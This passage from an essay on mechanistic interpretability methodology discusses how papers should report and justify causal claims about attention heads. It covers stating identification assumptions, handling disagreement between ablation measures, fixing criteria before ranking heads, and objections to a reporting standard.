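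If the code passes that check, the evidence supports a claim like this:

> Across five trained models, zero-ablating L0H1 with all other heads intact lowers the log-probability difference between "top" and "QCD" by 1.491 ± 0.051 on 5,000 top jets. Doing the same to L1H3 lowers it by 1.469 ± 0.054. One of these models has an AUC of 0.953 with only its six highest-scoring heads active, compared with 0.979 for the full model. For 200 random sets of six heads, the average AUC was 0.869, and eight sets reached at least 0.953. We have not tested other replacement values or the heads' effects on background jets.

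This version drops the paper's description of L0H1 as the "primary source", because that label relies mainly on the patching scores.

### Disclosing assumptions

Some papers claim more than the effect of one intervention, for example that a set of heads is the circuit for a task. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask such papers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured result supports a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric captures the behaviour in question.

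Their proposed norm has five parts:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the abstract makes a causal claim, the authors name the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
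5. The authors discuss how their conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu take this practice from econometrics, where papers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. In the IOI circuit, ablating the name movers makes the backup heads contribute more, so the assumption about parallel circuits is false. A paper that followed the practice would have to state that the drop in performance from ablating the name movers understates what they write in the intact model.

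Papers rarely state in full the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu audited ten papers covering circuit discovery and patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (which matches a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler causal model). None had a dedicated section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation measure, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and three more did so partially. An extension of the audit to 30 papers also found no dedicated section.

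These counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu deliberately chose the ten papers, and a single person coded them. Two people coded the 30, but they had only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the zero out of 30 adds little to the zero out of ten. The two coders also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation measure in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

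The audit's verdict that Wang and colleagues' IOI paper contains no test of assumptions is also debatable. They report that their circuit failed the completeness test on some subsets of heads, so they did test a central assumption, though they didn't label it as one.

Lin and Liu say their position does not depend on how common the problem is, but under the norm, a narrow claim needs less support than a broad one. Economists have to argue for their assumptions because they can't rerun history, whereas an analyst can rerun a network with a head replaced. The claim that ablating a head lowers the logit difference on a given type of prompt needs little more than a representative sample and correct code. Calling a set of heads *the* circuit also requires the assumptions about other pathways.

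Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They used a language model to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the method behind each claim, on a scale from association to intervention to counterfactual. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording as a stronger claim than the method supports. The figure fell to 47.0% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

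The true uncertainty is larger than that range. When seven language models rated the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures the risk of misreading and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

They also offer authors a seven-item checklist. It covers what the authors measured, what kind of evidence the method gives, what kind the claim requires, whether the two match, which alternatives remain, what the authors varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. But the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, while the study's coding rules treat "encodes", a very common word, as a counterfactual claim. A paper could therefore follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming in the study. Authors can avoid the problem by describing the measurement, as in "a linear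 classifier can predict Y from X".

### When measures disagree

When a head's direct and total effects differ, a paper should report both, explain the gap if it can, and limit its claim to what the two measurements support. Averaging them would hide the difference. A head with a direct effect of 2 logits and a total effect of 0 would get the same score as a head with an effect of 1 logit on both measures, though the two heads behave very differently.

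| Disagreement | Likely explanation | Check | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large direct effect, small total effect | Later components compensate, or already cancel part of the write | Compare their direct contributions before and after the ablation | The head writes the answer, but the model can largely do without it |
| Small direct effect, large total effect | Later components use the head's output | Path patching to those components | The head affects the answer through other components |
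| Large loss with zero ablation, small loss with mean ablation | The head writes much the same vector on every prompt | Measure how much its write varies | The head's average output matters on these prompts |
| Small loss from removal, large gain from restoration | Another head can do the same job | Ablate both heads together | The head is enough to restore the answer, but the model doesn't need it |
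| High score on one token's logit, low score on the logit difference | The head moves both logits together | Measure its effect on each logit | The head promotes a class of tokens without choosing between them |

For the name movers, a narrower claim might read: "Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 write the correct name in the intact model, but mean-ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate." Readers learn more from this than from either measurement alone. A paper that can't explain why two measures disagree can still report the disagreement and limit each claim to what its measure shows.

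### Choosing the criterion before the ranking

Six output metrics and six replacement values give 36 combinations, before the analyst chooses a unit or a cut-off. Suppose an irrelevant head has a 5% chance of passing the cut-off under each combination. If the combinations were independent, the head would pass at least one 84% of the time. Real combinations are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%. Authors who see all the rankings before choosing a criterion may also favor the ranking that puts the heads they expected at the top, without intending to mislead anyone.

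Authors can reduce this risk by choosing the criterion on a small pilot set, recording it with a date, and ranking the heads on new prompts. Huang's larger copying run weakened the evidence of specificity, which shows why it helps to commit in advance to reporting a result. If a problem appears only after the ranking, such as an accuracy score that is already zero in the intact model, authors can change the criterion as long as they report both rankings and the reason for the change.

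### Objections to a reporting standard

Stating the criterion takes only a few sentences, but additional experiments can require a lot of compute, and Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive tests may be impractical on the largest models. Authors can limit the extra tests to the heads they name. For the jet tagger, mean-ablating the six selected heads one at a time would take six more runs per trained model. If even that requires too much compute, they can report which tests they skipped and make a narrower claim.

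Formal requirements could also discourage exploratory work, which often starts with a researcher trying several measures. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage it. An exploratory paper could state, "We tried four metrics and report the one that separated the heads most clearly." Readers would then know that the ranking still needs a test on new prompts.

A standard that fixes the measure could also lock in a poor one. This is a serious concern because researchers still disagree about replacement values, and a rule requiring zero ablation would have held back work on the alternatives. A reporting standard can avoid this by requiring only that authors name the value they used. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the 2001 MIAME standard, which lists the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment. They want interpretability guidelines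 to stay open to revision and warn against treating them as definitive checklists of correctness. Their medical example shows how easily a reporting standard can also become a rule about which measure to use, since the auditors reject a study for using probability instead of the logit difference.

Some authors say they make no causal claim. Lin and Liu's norm exempts papers that avoid causal vocabulary, so a paper that reports only direct logit attribution could say only that a head "writes towards the answer". The word "important" is harder to exempt because most readers will take it to mean that the model depends on the head. Descriptive scores also need a stated criterion, including the prompts and the cut-off.

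Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could turn into boilerplate. A prototype from Lan and colleagues shows how this might happen. It uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence on ten points, including robustness and comparison with null baselines. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed eight of them. The tool evaluates only the text, so a well-written paper whose code ablates the wrong part of the model could also pass. Authors can guard against this by publishing their code and every head's score, so that others can rerun the ablations and compare the numbers.
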